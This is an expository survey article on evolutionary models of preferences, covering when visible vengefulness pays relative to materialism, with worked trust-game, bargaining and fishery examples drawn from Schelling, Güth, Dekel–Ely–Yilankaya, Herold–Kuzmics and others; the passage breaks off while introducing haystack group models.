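# When visible vengefulness pays: evolutionary models of vindictive and self-interested preferences

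## Why costly revenge is a puzzle, and how evolutionary models of preferences address it

Revenge is harm that a wronged person does to the wrongdoer, and the person taking it usually loses something too. Evolutionary models of preferences describe mathematically how desires, including the desire for revenge, spread through a population or die out. Economists have worked on such models since the 1970s, mostly to find out whether selection should leave only people who care about their own material gain. For revenge, the answer depends largely on whether others can recognize vengeful people in advance. Vengeful people can do better than self-interested people if they are recognized, but they usually lose that advantage otherwise.

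Revenge is puzzling because it comes after the harm is done and cannot undo it. Suppose a neighbor steals a farmer's sheep and eats it. Burning down the neighbor's barn will not bring the sheep back. It takes a night's work, may get the farmer hurt, and leaves the farmer worse off than the theft alone did. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) draw the evolutionary conclusion that if vengeful people keep bearing such losses and meeker people do not, the meek "should have inherited the earth long ago".

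Biologists usually explain revenge by kinship and economists by repeated dealings, but these explanations are incomplete. An owner who will live beside a thief for thirty years has a material reason to deter theft by punishing it. Friedman and Singh accept this reasoning for pairs who meet often and predictably, but humans also deal once with strangers, and after a stranger's one-off wrong there is no future relationship to protect. Avengers may keep selfish people in line, but that doesn't solve the puzzle, because the avenger still bears the losses from taking revenge, and a slightly less vengeful person loses less.

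### Threats and the wish to carry them out

Fear of revenge can deter thieves, but only if they expect the victim to carry it out. Once a sheep has been stolen, its owner gains nothing by burning the thief's barn, so a thief who thinks the owner is sensible won't expect it to happen. Game theorists call a threat non-credible when carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest, which is how the term is used in *Credible Threats* (2025).

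Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes threats to do what the threatener would do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked, from threats to do something that would hurt both sides, such as ramming a car that will not give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The threatener would gain nothing by carrying out the second kind of threat, whether or not the other side has already acted. But the threatener does have an incentive to be bound to it, because a threat that works never needs carrying out. Schelling recommends a commitment device, which is anything that binds a person to an act that will be against their interest when the time comes.

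In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he won't pay more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet; otherwise, Schelling remarks, the buyer has given up flexibility without gaining anything.

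A real craving for revenge can make a threat credible, as the bet does. Schelling wrote that a threatener might pretend to have such a craving, but that the option is probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful". Someone who wants badly enough to see the thief suffer will burn the barn whatever the consequences for himself, and a thief who knows this will steal elsewhere. (The economist Robert Frank later built a theory of the emotions on this idea.) In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) made the general point that a deterrent threat works only because of what the other player expects. If an owner's craving for revenge is secret, it won't deter the thief, so the owner loses the sheep and then also suffers the consequences of burning the barn.

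### What people want and what makes them multiply

Schelling was writing about tactics, but people do not choose their temper as a tactic. If vengefulness is a standing trait, we need to explain why it has survived. Selection might explain it, provided the model separates two meanings of "benefit", getting what one wants and gaining fitness. A person's *preference type* is what the person wants, and it guides choices. *Fitness*, or material payoff, is what an encounter yields in resources or offspring, and it determines whether the type spreads. A *materialist* wants only material payoff, so the two coincide. A *vengeful type* also gains satisfaction from harming someone who has wronged it, but this satisfaction adds nothing to its fitness. The satisfaction explains why the owner sets the fire, while the number of such owners in the next generation depends on material payoffs, which here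 means sheep, barns and injuries.

The *indirect evolutionary approach* links preferences and fitness in a loop, which Alger (2022) describes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. Individuals inherit preferences, which determine how they behave when they meet. Their behavior determines their fitness, and fitness determines how common each type is in the next round. Earlier evolutionary game theory left out preferences and treated each individual as programmed to play one strategy.

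The middle step matters because people with preferences adjust their behavior to whoever they are dealing with. A thief treats a known hothead differently from a known pushover. A preference can therefore raise its owner's fitness by changing what somebody else does, even while it makes the owner's choices worse. This is how Schelling's argument enters the biology. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the approach mainly to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, in which players could see each other's preferences. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, then used it to study why people might retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage.

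Modelers usually assume that behavior settles much faster than preferences change. For a given mix of types, they first find an equilibrium, a state in which nobody could better satisfy their own preferences by acting differently, and then compare the types' fitness. Preferences can be passed on culturally as well as genetically, as when children adopt their family's moral code or adults copy people who are doing well. Friedman and Singh expect the slow changes in vengefulness to be mostly cultural, with some genetic part in the capacity for anger.

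### The trust game

Friedman and Singh's model is small enough to work through by hand. Two strangers, a first mover and a partner, meet once. The first mover can opt out or trust the partner. If trusted, the partner can cooperate or betray.

| What happens | First mover's fitness | Partner's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| First mover opts out | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, then cooperation | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, then betrayal, no revenge | −1 | 2 |
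| Trust, then betrayal, then revenge | −1 − *v* | 2 − *v*/*c* |

Without the last row, a materialist partner will betray, because betrayal gives the partner 2 instead of 1. The first mover foresees a payoff of −1 and opts out, so both get 0 although both could have had 1.

Now let the first mover strike back after a betrayal. Taking *h* units of fitness from the partner costs the first mover *ch*, where *c* is the price of one unit of harm. A vengeful first mover who has suffered a betrayal chooses *h* to maximize

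−1 − *ch* + *v* ln *h*

in which the last term is the satisfaction of revenge and *v* measures how strongly the person feels it. The best choice comes where one more unit of harm brings as much satisfaction as it costs, *v*/*h* = *c*. So the harm is *v*/*c* and the bill comes to exactly *v*. The logarithm is there for convenience. Friedman and Singh's main results need only that both the harm and the bill rise with *v*, over a wide enough range.

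A partner who can see *v* earns 1 from cooperating and 2 − *v*/*c* from betraying, so the partner earns more by cooperating exactly when *v* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the vengeful type would respond to betrayal by spending 2 to inflict a loss of 4, leaving the avenger at −3 and the traitor at −2. The partner therefore cooperates, the first mover can safely trust, and both earn 1 without any revenge taking place. A materialist first mover has *v* = 0, expects betrayal, opts out and earns 0.

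Visible vengefulness therefore benefits both players in this game, but a small amount has no benefit. A first mover with *v* = 0.3 would inflict a loss of only 0.6, which leaves a traitor with 1.4, still more than 1. The partner betrays, so this mildly vengeful person does best to opt out, as a materialist would. A large population of materialists therefore cannot become vengeful through small steps that each bring a gain. Friedman and Singh list how *v* first gets past *c* among their open questions, with small groups as one possible place for the trait to start.

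They also address two challenges that the economist Larry Samuelson set for the whole approach in 2001. The first is to show that the favored preferences still emerge when they compete against a full range of alternatives, instead of the handful a modeler picked. The second is to show that they emerge when others cannot see them perfectly. The calculation above meets neither challenge, because it compares only a few values of *v* and assumes the partner sees *v* perfectly.

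### When a type can hold its ground

To say that a type "does better" is not yet to say that it will take over or stay. The standard test imagines a population in which everyone is alike and asks what happens when a few different individuals, the mutants, turn up. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) is one that, once common, does strictly better than any rare alternative. Cressman and Apaloo (2016) quote the biologist John Maynard Smith's wording from 1982, that if everyone adopts it "no mutant strategy could invade the population under the influence of natural selection". In symbols, write π(*a* | *b*) for the payoff to *a* against *b*. Then *s* is an ESS if, for every alternative *m*, either

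π(*s* | *s*) > π(*m* | *s*), or π(*s* | *s*) = π(*m* | *s*) and π(*s* | *m*) > π(*m* | *m*).

The part after "or" deals with mutants who tie with the majority and may then gain from meeting each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple example. Two players earn 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each otherwise. In a population of B-players, a lone A-player also earns 1, so it is at no disadvantage. If a second A-player appears and the two meet, they earn 2 each, so A can spread and B cannot last, even though B is a best reply to itself.

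*Neutral stability* is the weaker condition in which rare alternatives may do as well as the common strategy but not better. Torstensson, an economist at Lund University, explains that theorists turn to it because many games have no ESS, and Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, make the same observation about many games of interest in economics. The trust game under full visibility is an example. If every first mover has *v* = 2, a visible materialist earns 0 while the others earn 1, and so disappears. But a milder avenger with *v* = 1 also exceeds *c* = 0.5, so it also gets cooperation and earns 1. Selection favors neither type of avenger, and the population can drift between them. Torstensson cautions that all such criteria test whether an established strategy can resist newcomers, but don't explain how it became established.

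For movement over time, modelers most often use the *replicator dynamics*, under which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The equation comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. If *x* is the share of vengeful first movers in the visible trust game, they earn 1, materialists earn 0 and the average is *x*, so the rule becomes

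d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*).

When a tenth of first movers are vengeful, their share grows at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per unit of time. Growth is fastest when half are vengeful and slows as materialists become scarce. If none are vengeful (*x* = 0), the share stays at zero, because the rule cannot create new types. Taylor and Jonker derived the rule from rates of reproduction, but imitation can also produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens if people occasionally compare their payoff with that of someone picked at random, and copy a more successful person with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

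### How much others can see

*Observability* is how likely a player is to learn the other's preference type before acting, and how accurately. Alger and Weibull's survey concentrates on two extremes: complete information, where everyone knows the types of the people they are dealing with, and incomplete information, where each person's type is private and others know at most how common each type is. Friedman and Singh model the cases in between with an error rate. At 0.1, one vengeful person in ten looks harmless and one harmless person in ten looks vengeful. At 0.5, how a person looks gives no information about their type.

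Alger gives an example of how much this can matter, with two people fishing the same lake. Someone who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets a fitness of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². Two materialists each settle on an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16. Now add a rare spiteful type, who subtracts half of the other's fitness from its own when ranking outcomes. (Spite differs from vengefulness in that it needs no provocation.) A materialist who can see that the other is spiteful expects heavy fishing and cuts its own effort to about 3.87. The spiteful one chooses an effort of about 4.52 and gets a fitness of roughly 16.02, slightly more than 16, so the spiteful type can invade.

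When players cannot see each other's types, materialists do better than spiteful players. Materialists nearly always meet other materialists, so they keep fishing at an effort of 4. Alger's formulas then give the spiteful type an effort of 4.5 and a fitness of 15.75. It still overfishes, but its opponents don't fish less in response, so the extra effort is wasted. Hidden types also remove the advantage of vengefulness in the trust game, because a partner who cannot tell the types apart must treat them alike, and the materialist avoids the losses from carrying out revenge. Samuelson raises the further concern that when types are imperfectly visible, evolution favors people who can appear more committed than they are.

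### What different kinds of evidence can show

The firmest results in this field are proofs. In the trust game, for example, visible avengers outdo materialists whenever *v* exceeds *c*, which follows arithmetically from the model's assumptions. Observations can't overturn this result, but they can show that a real setting departs from the assumptions, for instance because people misjudge each other's tempers or betray by accident. Population models of a particular setting, such as a shared fishery or a region without courts, make the assumptions more realistic, but each added detail makes the result less general.

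Researchers use simulations when the algebra becomes unmanageable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known simulation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which populations divided a cake of ten slices, starting from randomly chosen mixes of demands. In about 62% of runs, the equal split took over. A modest tendency for players to meet others who made the same demand made that result almost certain. Such simulations can show how far an outcome depends on the starting point or on who meets whom, but according to the encyclopedia, their bearing on human history depends on how well the replicator dynamics match the forces that shaped people.

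Laboratory experiments can test the models' assumptions that strangers can recognize a vengeful person and that they behave better toward one. Experimenters can control what each subject knows, which is the variable in question, but an hour's winnings are a poor proxy for fitness. Field data from herding communities or fisheries are more closely tied to livelihoods and survival. However, researchers cannot randomly assign vengefulness in these settings, so its effects are hard to separate from those of wealth, kin and weak policing.

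AI systems are an unusual case because one program can sometimes read another's code before dealing with it. Studies of such programs can test what happens when dispositions really are visible. The models' account of selection applies less easily, since programs don't have offspring and mostly developers and customers decide which ones get copied.

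## Models in which everyone can see everyone's preferences

The first evolutionary models of preferences assumed that players see each other's preferences exactly. Real people rarely can, but the assumption keeps the mathematics manageable and provides favorable conditions for testing whether visible vengefulness pays.

### A taste for resisting unfair treatment

Güth and Yaari's 1992 paper dealt with people who resist unfair treatment even though giving in would leave them materially better off. In a 1995 follow-up, Güth showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can reproduce more successfully than others. A small bargaining game with made-up numbers illustrates the reasoning.

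Two people have ten units of food to divide. The proposer offers either an equal split or an unfair one, keeping eight units and giving two. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A materialist responder accepts two units because two is more than nothing, and a proposer who can see this keeps eight. If a responder instead has a taste for resisting, refusing an unfair offer gives them satisfaction worth *m* units, and they refuse if *m* is greater than 2. A proposer who can see this offers the equal split, because the unfair offer would leave the proposer with nothing. The resister therefore gets five units without having to refuse anything.

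If a coin toss decides who proposes, resisters and materialists do equally well as proposers, because only the responder's taste matters. As responders, resisters get three units more than materialists, so their average advantage is 1.5 units per encounter. This advantage is the same however common resisters are, so their taste spreads from any starting share. Mimics who look ready to refuse but then accept could undermine this result, a weakness that *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) attributes to the whole approach.

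In the trust game, visible vengefulness made both players better off, but in this game resistance creates no food. People average five units per encounter whether the population is made up of materialists or resisters. The taste for resistance spreads only because resisters get a larger share than the materialists around them.

Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, combined bargaining of this kind with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. A strong taste for reciprocity evolved in their model, but little concern for equality as such. This fits the reasoning above, since a dictator who cares about equality gives money away for nothing in return, while a taste for retaliation costs nothing when there is no opportunity to retaliate.

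### Why a small bias usually pays

Güth's result concerns a particular taste, but Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) proved a much more general one in *What to Maximize If You Must*. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every kind of bias away from material self-interest, some amount of the bias raises its owner's fitness if the other player can see it. So as long as fitter types grow faster, the population will not end up consisting only of materialists.

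The proof rests on a simple piece of calculus. Let τ be the strength of a player's bias, with τ = 0 for a materialist. The player chooses *x*, the other player chooses *y*, and π is the biased player's fitness. A change in τ affects fitness in two ways:

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dτ) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dτ)

The first term is the direct effect, through the player's own action. It is zero at τ = 0, because a materialist has already chosen the *x* that maximizes fitness, so a small change in *x* has almost no effect on fitness. The second term is the indirect effect, through the other player's response, and it usually isn't zero. When it isn't, a small bias in one direction, positive or negative, raises the player's fitness.

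Alger's lake example shows how large these effects are. Two materialists there each had a fitness of 16. In the table, one player instead puts a negative weight on the other's fitness, and the second player, still a materialist, can see that weight.

| Weight on the other's fitness | Own effort | Other's effort | Own fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| −0.1 | 4.11 | 3.97 | 16.04 |
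| −0.27 | 4.28 | 3.93 | 16.07 |
| −0.5 | 4.52 | 3.87 | 16.02 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 3.75 | 15.63 |

At a weight of −0.1, the extra fishing would lower the spiteful player's payoff by about 0.011 if the other player did not react. But the other player fishes less in response, which raises the spiteful player's payoff by about 0.054. Halving the weight to −0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter but the gain only to a half, so a small enough amount of spite always raises the player's payoff here. At −1, the spiteful player overfishes so much that spite lowers its payoff even when its preferences are fully visible.

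Whether the surviving bias is spite or altruism depends on the game. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, derived a rule for this under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. For two people in the same position who care about each other's fitness, spite survives if more effort by one makes extra effort by the other less worthwhile, and altruism survives if it makes that effort more worthwhile. Spite survives on the lake because one person's fishing leaves fewer fish for the other. Altruism survives when two people build a boat and each one's work makes the other's more valuable, because a visible altruist works harder and the partner responds by working harder too. Heifetz and colleagues cite earlier models by Possajennikov and by Bolle in which spite is stable, and others by Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi in which people care about doing better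 than their rivals.

These theorems therefore undermine the evolutionary case for pure self-interest without supporting revenge in particular. They are also relevant to how vengefulness could start. Mild vengefulness was useless in the trust game, where the partner could only cooperate or betray. If partners can cheat by any amount, and cheat slightly less when they see slightly more vengefulness, it might grow in small steps that each bring a gain.

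As spite becomes common on the lake, though, the best weight settles at −0.2. Everyone then fishes with an effort of about 4.17 and gets a fitness of about 15.63, which is less than the materialists had. If they all cut their effort to 3.33, they would get 16.67. In this calculation, selection acts only on how much weight people put on each other's fitness. The result can change when other preferences also compete.

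### The secret handshake

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let every possible ranking of outcomes compete. They worked with symmetric games, in which both players have the same choices and payoffs, and they called an outcome efficient if no other strategy would give players more fitness when everybody used it. With full visibility, they proved, a stable outcome must be efficient. They also proved that an efficient outcome is stable if it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who changed strategy alone would lose by it. (Self-interested behavior does much better in their results when nobody can see anyone's preferences.)

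The first theorem relies on the secret handshake, an idea that Arthur Robson introduced and named in 1990. For example, two players might get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If everyone else plays A, a lone mutant who always plays B gets 0 and dies out.

Now suppose that a few mutants are indifferent between all outcomes. Any choice suits them equally well, so they can play A with the incumbents and B with each other. If their share of the population is ε, they earn on average

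(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε

while the incumbents go on earning 1. At a share of 1% the mutants earn 1.01, and at 10% they earn 1.10. Their advantage is tiny at first because they seldom meet each other, but it grows as they spread. The same thing can happen on the lake. Mutants who fish with an effort of 4.17 beside the incumbents and 3.33 beside each other can invade the spiteful population.

Robson's mutants recognize each other by a signal that the incumbents don't notice. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, remark that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's handshake "is not really secret", because the incumbents can recognize the mutants too. The incumbents have no reason to treat them differently, since they care only about outcomes and the mutants act like everyone else toward them.

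The theorem relies on mutants who are indifferent among all outcomes. These mutants could play B with the incumbents and fail to invade, but the theorem requires only that they might coordinate well, because a stable outcome has to withstand every equilibrium that could follow their arrival. The theorem identifies populations that are open to invasion but gives little indication of how soon a successful invader will appear.

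### Which kinds of vengefulness can last

When vengefulness deters wrongs without anyone having to take revenge, mutants who recognize each other by a "secret handshake" can't improve on the outcome by coordinating. In the trust game, such vengefulness leads to cooperation, and no other outcome gives either player more without giving the other less.

Suppose, however, that one partner in ten betrays by accident, perhaps because a storm destroys the goods, and the first mover takes revenge anyway. With the earlier numbers, a first mover with *v* = 2 loses 3 in these encounters and gains 1 in the others, so it averages 0.6 and its partner averages 0.7. A milder avenger with *v* = 0.6 still deters deliberate betrayal, since harm costs *c* = 0.5 per unit. It averages 0.74 and its partner averages 0.98. When accidents happen, then, the avenger that does best is the one with the lowest *v* that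 still deters betrayal.

Mutants in both roles could do better still. They would treat incumbents as everyone else does, but among themselves they would cooperate whenever they could and leave accidents unpunished. In these encounters, first movers would average 0.8 and their partners 1.1. Their advantage is large over fierce avengers and small over mild ones, so vengefulness is most exposed to invasion where it does a lot of useless harm, as it would in a feud where every act of revenge provokes another.

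Full visibility also weakens the claim that trust needs revenge. If partners can show that they would hate to betray anyone, first movers can trust them without being vengeful. Opting out gives both players 0, so a first mover who trusts and a partner who cooperates can invade a population where everyone opts out, without either threatening revenge.

### Games in which the players have different roles

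The trust and bargaining games give the two players different choices, so the theorems for symmetric games don't directly cover them. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extended the analysis by drawing each player from a separate population, such as buyers and sellers. They proved that with full visibility a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. In two-player games, every Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is stable for some set of preferences.

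This is a weaker kind of efficiency, and in the bargaining game it allows unfair divisions. An 8–2 division is Pareto efficient, like a 5–5 division, because the proposer would lose by moving to equality. It is also a strict equilibrium if the responder accepts any offer, because the proposer would lose by offering more and the responder would lose by refusing. Tu and Juang's theorem therefore implies that some preferences make the unfair division stable. For example, if proposers would make the greedy offer to anybody, a visible resister refuses it, gets nothing, and does worse than a responder who accepts the two units.

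The taste for resisting became more common in the earlier calculation because proposers wanted food and adjusted their offers to get it. If proposers are visibly stubborn, visible resistance doesn't help. Likewise, revenge deters only people who care what the avenger will do to them.

Visible preferences can also support a good outcome that would break down under self-interest. Tu and Juang use Richard Dawkins's parental care game, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Each cell lists the male's fitness first.

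| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful male | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering male | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

A materialist male who meets a fast female philanders, so (5, 5) cannot last among materialists. Their only equilibrium is a mixture in which males average 2.5 and females 1.25. But suppose that females are willing to be fast only with a male who is certain to be faithful, and that males are content to be faithful. A mutant male who wants to philander can't hide it, so the females are coy with him and he gets 0 instead of 5. He could get 15 only from a mutant female who was fast with him anyway, and she would lose 5. The pair (5, 5) is therefore stable. Being coy with a philanderer is also in the females' material interest, whereas an avenger has to want something that goes against its own.

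The stability guarantee for efficient strict equilibria fails with three or more players. Tu and Juang construct games in which mutants from different populations gain on average across their encounters, even though every joint departure from the established behavior hurts at least one participant. They restore stability with a stricter condition, that no group of players can maintain its combined payoff by departing together. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (2018) relates an outcome's efficiency to the number of simultaneous mutations it can withstand. A quarrel that draws in allies has more than two players, so two-player results may not apply to it.

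### Preferences about who the other person is

The players in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model care about what happens but not about whom it happens with. Real anger also depends on the other person. A farmer may want a thief to suffer and yet forgive an honest neighbor who took the same sheep by mistake. Herold and Kuzmics therefore allowed preferences to depend on the other player's preference type, as Sethi and Somanathan had done for reciprocators in 2001, and the efficiency result no longer held.

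In the game with choices A and B, suppose that the incumbents play A with their own kind and want to minimize the fitness of everybody else. The most that an outsider can guarantee itself is 2/3, by playing A two times in three and B one time in three. Incumbents who try to hurt outsiders can hold them to that or less. If mutants make up 1% of the population and get 2 from each other, they average at most

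0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.68

while the incumbents average at least 0.99. The secret handshake fails, and the population goes on playing A although B would pay everyone twice as much.

Herold and Kuzmics proved that this works in any symmetric two-player game, for any symmetric outcome that gives players more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. It also works when players see each other's preferences slightly imperfectly. They conclude that the indirect evolutionary approach has almost no power to predict outcomes when preferences are observable, and suggest that separate societies could play the same game in very different ways.

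Types that treat everyone alike are fragile by comparison, even when their behavior is efficient. Herold and Kuzmics consider games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can get more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. The incumbents could drift into a type that behaves exactly as they do among themselves but would cooperate with a certain kind of newcomer even when exploited. Selection doesn't act against this weakness until such newcomers arrive and exploit the whole population.

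Wasteful vengefulness can last if vengeful people are also hostile to anyone who seems likely to behave differently. Herold and Kuzmics call hostility to those who are not one's own kind "an unfortunate, yet common, human trait". But this hostility depends on what people are, whereas revenge depends on what they have done, so the theorem explains xenophobia better than it explains revenge. The theorem also concerns populations in which nearly everyone already has the trait. A lone xenophobe among materialists would be in conflict with almost everyone it met, and the proof gives no reason to expect it to prosper.

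All these models pair people at random. When people can choose their partners, they can respond to bad treatment by leaving. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) finds that purely selfish types can then fail because they get stuck in inefficient behavior. Types that care only about the pair's total fitness can also fail, because they accept a bad share of it.

Two other kinds of preference do well in Wang and Wu's model when types are visible. People with the first kind put efficiency first and their own payoff second. Someone who gets too little can find another person of the same kind and agree on an equal division, so the option of leaving largely replaces the threat of refusal from the bargaining game. People with the second kind enjoy dealing only with others like themselves, and they maximize the total payoff when they do. They can stay together without harming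 outsiders, and they keep their advantage even when preferences are private.

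## Models in which preferences are hidden

Vengefulness loses its advantage in the trust game when partners cannot see it. Several theorists have proved more generally that selection favors materialist behavior when preferences are hidden. They assume large populations that mix at random, and some kinds of vengefulness can survive in smaller or more structured populations.

### The argument for materialism

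In these models, members of a large population meet at random. They know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing. A single mutant with a new preference barely changes the mix, so everyone it meets behaves as before, and its fitness depends only on its own choices. A materialist mutant wants to maximize its fitness, so it makes the best choice given how the others behave. Any other type of mutant does equally well at best.

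When preferences are hidden, the other player cannot respond to a bias, so the indirect effect in the previous section's formula disappears. A tiny bias then barely lowers a player's material payoff, and a larger one usually lowers it more, but no bias raises it.

### What the theorems establish

In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) assumed little about selection except that fitter types grow faster. They proved that when preferences are hidden, a materialist population can resist small invasions in essentially any standard setting, and that in a large set of settings materialists prevail from any starting mix. Both results require the population to be divided into many subgroups, within which people interact.

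Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved that play across the whole population must end up as a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could gain fitness by acting differently on their own. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) confirmed this. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, summarizes their argument as being that materialist mutants can destabilize any outcome that isn't such an equilibrium. The 2007 paper also contains a partial converse, that evolution can sustain any strict equilibrium of the material game.

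A theorem about behavior does not rule out people who aren't materialists but act as materialists would. Someone who enjoys cheating for its own sake does as well in a prisoner's dilemma as someone who cheats for gain, so selection favors neither.

Vengefulness could survive in the same way if nobody ever acted on it. Suppose all first movers in the trust game are vengeful, all partners know this, and nobody makes mistakes. Partners cooperate, so the avengers never lose fitness by taking revenge. No one could gain fitness by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the material game. But Ely and Yilankaya also proved that, under weak further assumptions, behavior must be a *perfect* equilibrium, one that still makes sense if people occasionally make mistakes. After an accidental betrayal, avengers lose fitness by taking revenge, while materialists avoid that loss.

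### The trust game with hidden types

Suppose a share *x* of first movers have *v* = 2 and the rest are materialists. A partner who cannot tell them apart expects revenge with probability *x*. Revenge lowers the traitor's payoff by 4, so a partner earns 2 − 4*x* on average by betraying and 1 by cooperating. Partners therefore cooperate if at least a quarter of first movers are vengeful.

Now let everyone do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. In Friedman and Singh's examples, a first mover twists an ankle and has to depend on the partner, or a partner means to cooperate but oversleeps. While vengeful types are common enough, both types of first mover try to trust. A materialist's average fitness is

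0.95 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1) = 0.855

and an avenger's, with a loss of 3 instead of 1 after each betrayal, is

0.95 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3) = 0.760.

| Vengeful share of first movers | Partners try to | Materialist's fitness | Avenger's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a quarter | Cooperate | 0.855 | 0.760 |
| Below a quarter | Betray | −0.045 | −0.140 |

Below a quarter, both types try to opt out and trust only by accident. In both rows, 4.75% of encounters end in betrayal and the avenger loses an extra 2 each time, so the two types' payoffs differ by 0.095.

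Under the replicator dynamics, the share of avengers falls from one half to one quarter in about 12 units of time. Until then, materialists benefit from protection that avengers give up fitness to provide. Cooperation then collapses, and the partners' average fitness drops from 0.95 to 0.05. Everyone would be better off with more avengers, but vengefulness keeps declining because each avenger would still do better as a materialist.

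Avengers can't reveal themselves by trusting, either. A materialist gains from trusting if partners cooperate more than half the time, but an avenger has more to lose and gains only if they cooperate more than three-quarters of the time.

The same happens when vengefulness varies by degrees. Partners respond to the average *v* among the people who trust them, which has to be at least 0.5 to deter betrayal. Someone with *v* = 1.9 is betrayed no more often than someone with *v* = 2 and loses slightly less each time they take revenge. Each small reduction in *v* therefore benefits the individual, even though the reductions together remove the deterrent.

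### When people misjudge each other

The argument for materialism assumes that people know how others behave, and Gamba questions this. Someone who never tries a risky act may never discover that it would have paid. In Gamba's example, two players take turns deciding whether to stop a game:

| Who stops | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player, at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player | 0 | 2 |
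| First player, on the second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody | 2 | 4 |

Materialists who expect others to stop will stop at the first opportunity, so they never learn what would have happened if they had continued. Altruists want the largest total payoff, so they never stop. If altruists make up a share *q* of the population and everyone plays each role half the time, altruists earn an average of 3*q* and materialists earn 0.5 + *q*. Altruists therefore do better when they make up more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are.

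Mistaken beliefs could also deter betrayal in the trust game. If partners kept believing that most first movers were vengeful, they might never betray anyone on purpose and so never discover their mistake. This would preserve deterrence for a while but wouldn't help the avengers, who would still lose more than materialists after accidental betrayals. Those accidents would also give partners a chance to learn the truth.

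### Small groups, where revenge hurts rivals

In a small population, inflicting a loss on one person can put the avenger ahead because it lowers the average payoff, an effect that is negligible in a large population. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, show this with a bargaining game over two units. The proposer offers either one unit or a small amount ε, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role. Proposers know how many people would refuse the small offer, but not who they are.

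In a group of ten people, three of them vengeful, with ε = 0.1, most responders accept anything, so all proposers are greedy. A materialist gets 1.9 from each of the six other materialists and 0.1 from each of the nine people who make it an offer, a total of 12.3. A vengeful person refuses every offer but gets 1.9 from each of the seven materialists, a total of 13.3. The vengeful person does better because people don't make offers to themselves, so a vengeful proposer faces only two vengeful responders, while a materialist faces three.

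In general, the extra accepted offer is worth 2 − ε, and refusing everyone's offers forfeits ε(*N* − 1) in a population of *N*. Vengeful types therefore do better when *N* is less than 2/ε, which is 20 here. They spread until everyone makes fair offers because too many people would refuse greedy ones. In this example, that takes six out of ten people. After that, both types earn the same.

Huck and Oechssler extended the result to populations of any size that live in groups smaller than 2/ε. With rare mutations, almost all offers are fair in the long run. Proposers are fair only because they fear refusal, and the result requires that they can adjust their offers. If people instead inherited fixed strategies, those who accept any offer could spread by chance while offers were fair, and greedy proposers could then exploit them.

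The limit on group size is high only because someone who refuses gives up just 0.1 to take 1.9 from someone else. In the earlier division of ten units, where the unfair offer was two, the same calculation gives a limit of fewer than five people. If avengers lose half as much as they take from their targets, as in the trust game, revenge brings a relative gain only in a population of two. The gain also vanishes as the population grows, which is probably why Ok and Vega-Redondo's theorem requires many subgroups.

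### Groups that adapt to their own members

Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, found another way for hidden vengefulness to survive, even in an infinite population where harming rivals brings no relative gain. In the model, people live in small groups that form at random, last for a while and then break up. Biologists call this a haystack model, after Maynard Smith's example of mice that breed in separate haystacks over the summer and mix at harvest. Group members cannot tell who is vengeful, but they learn how their group as a whole tends to respond.

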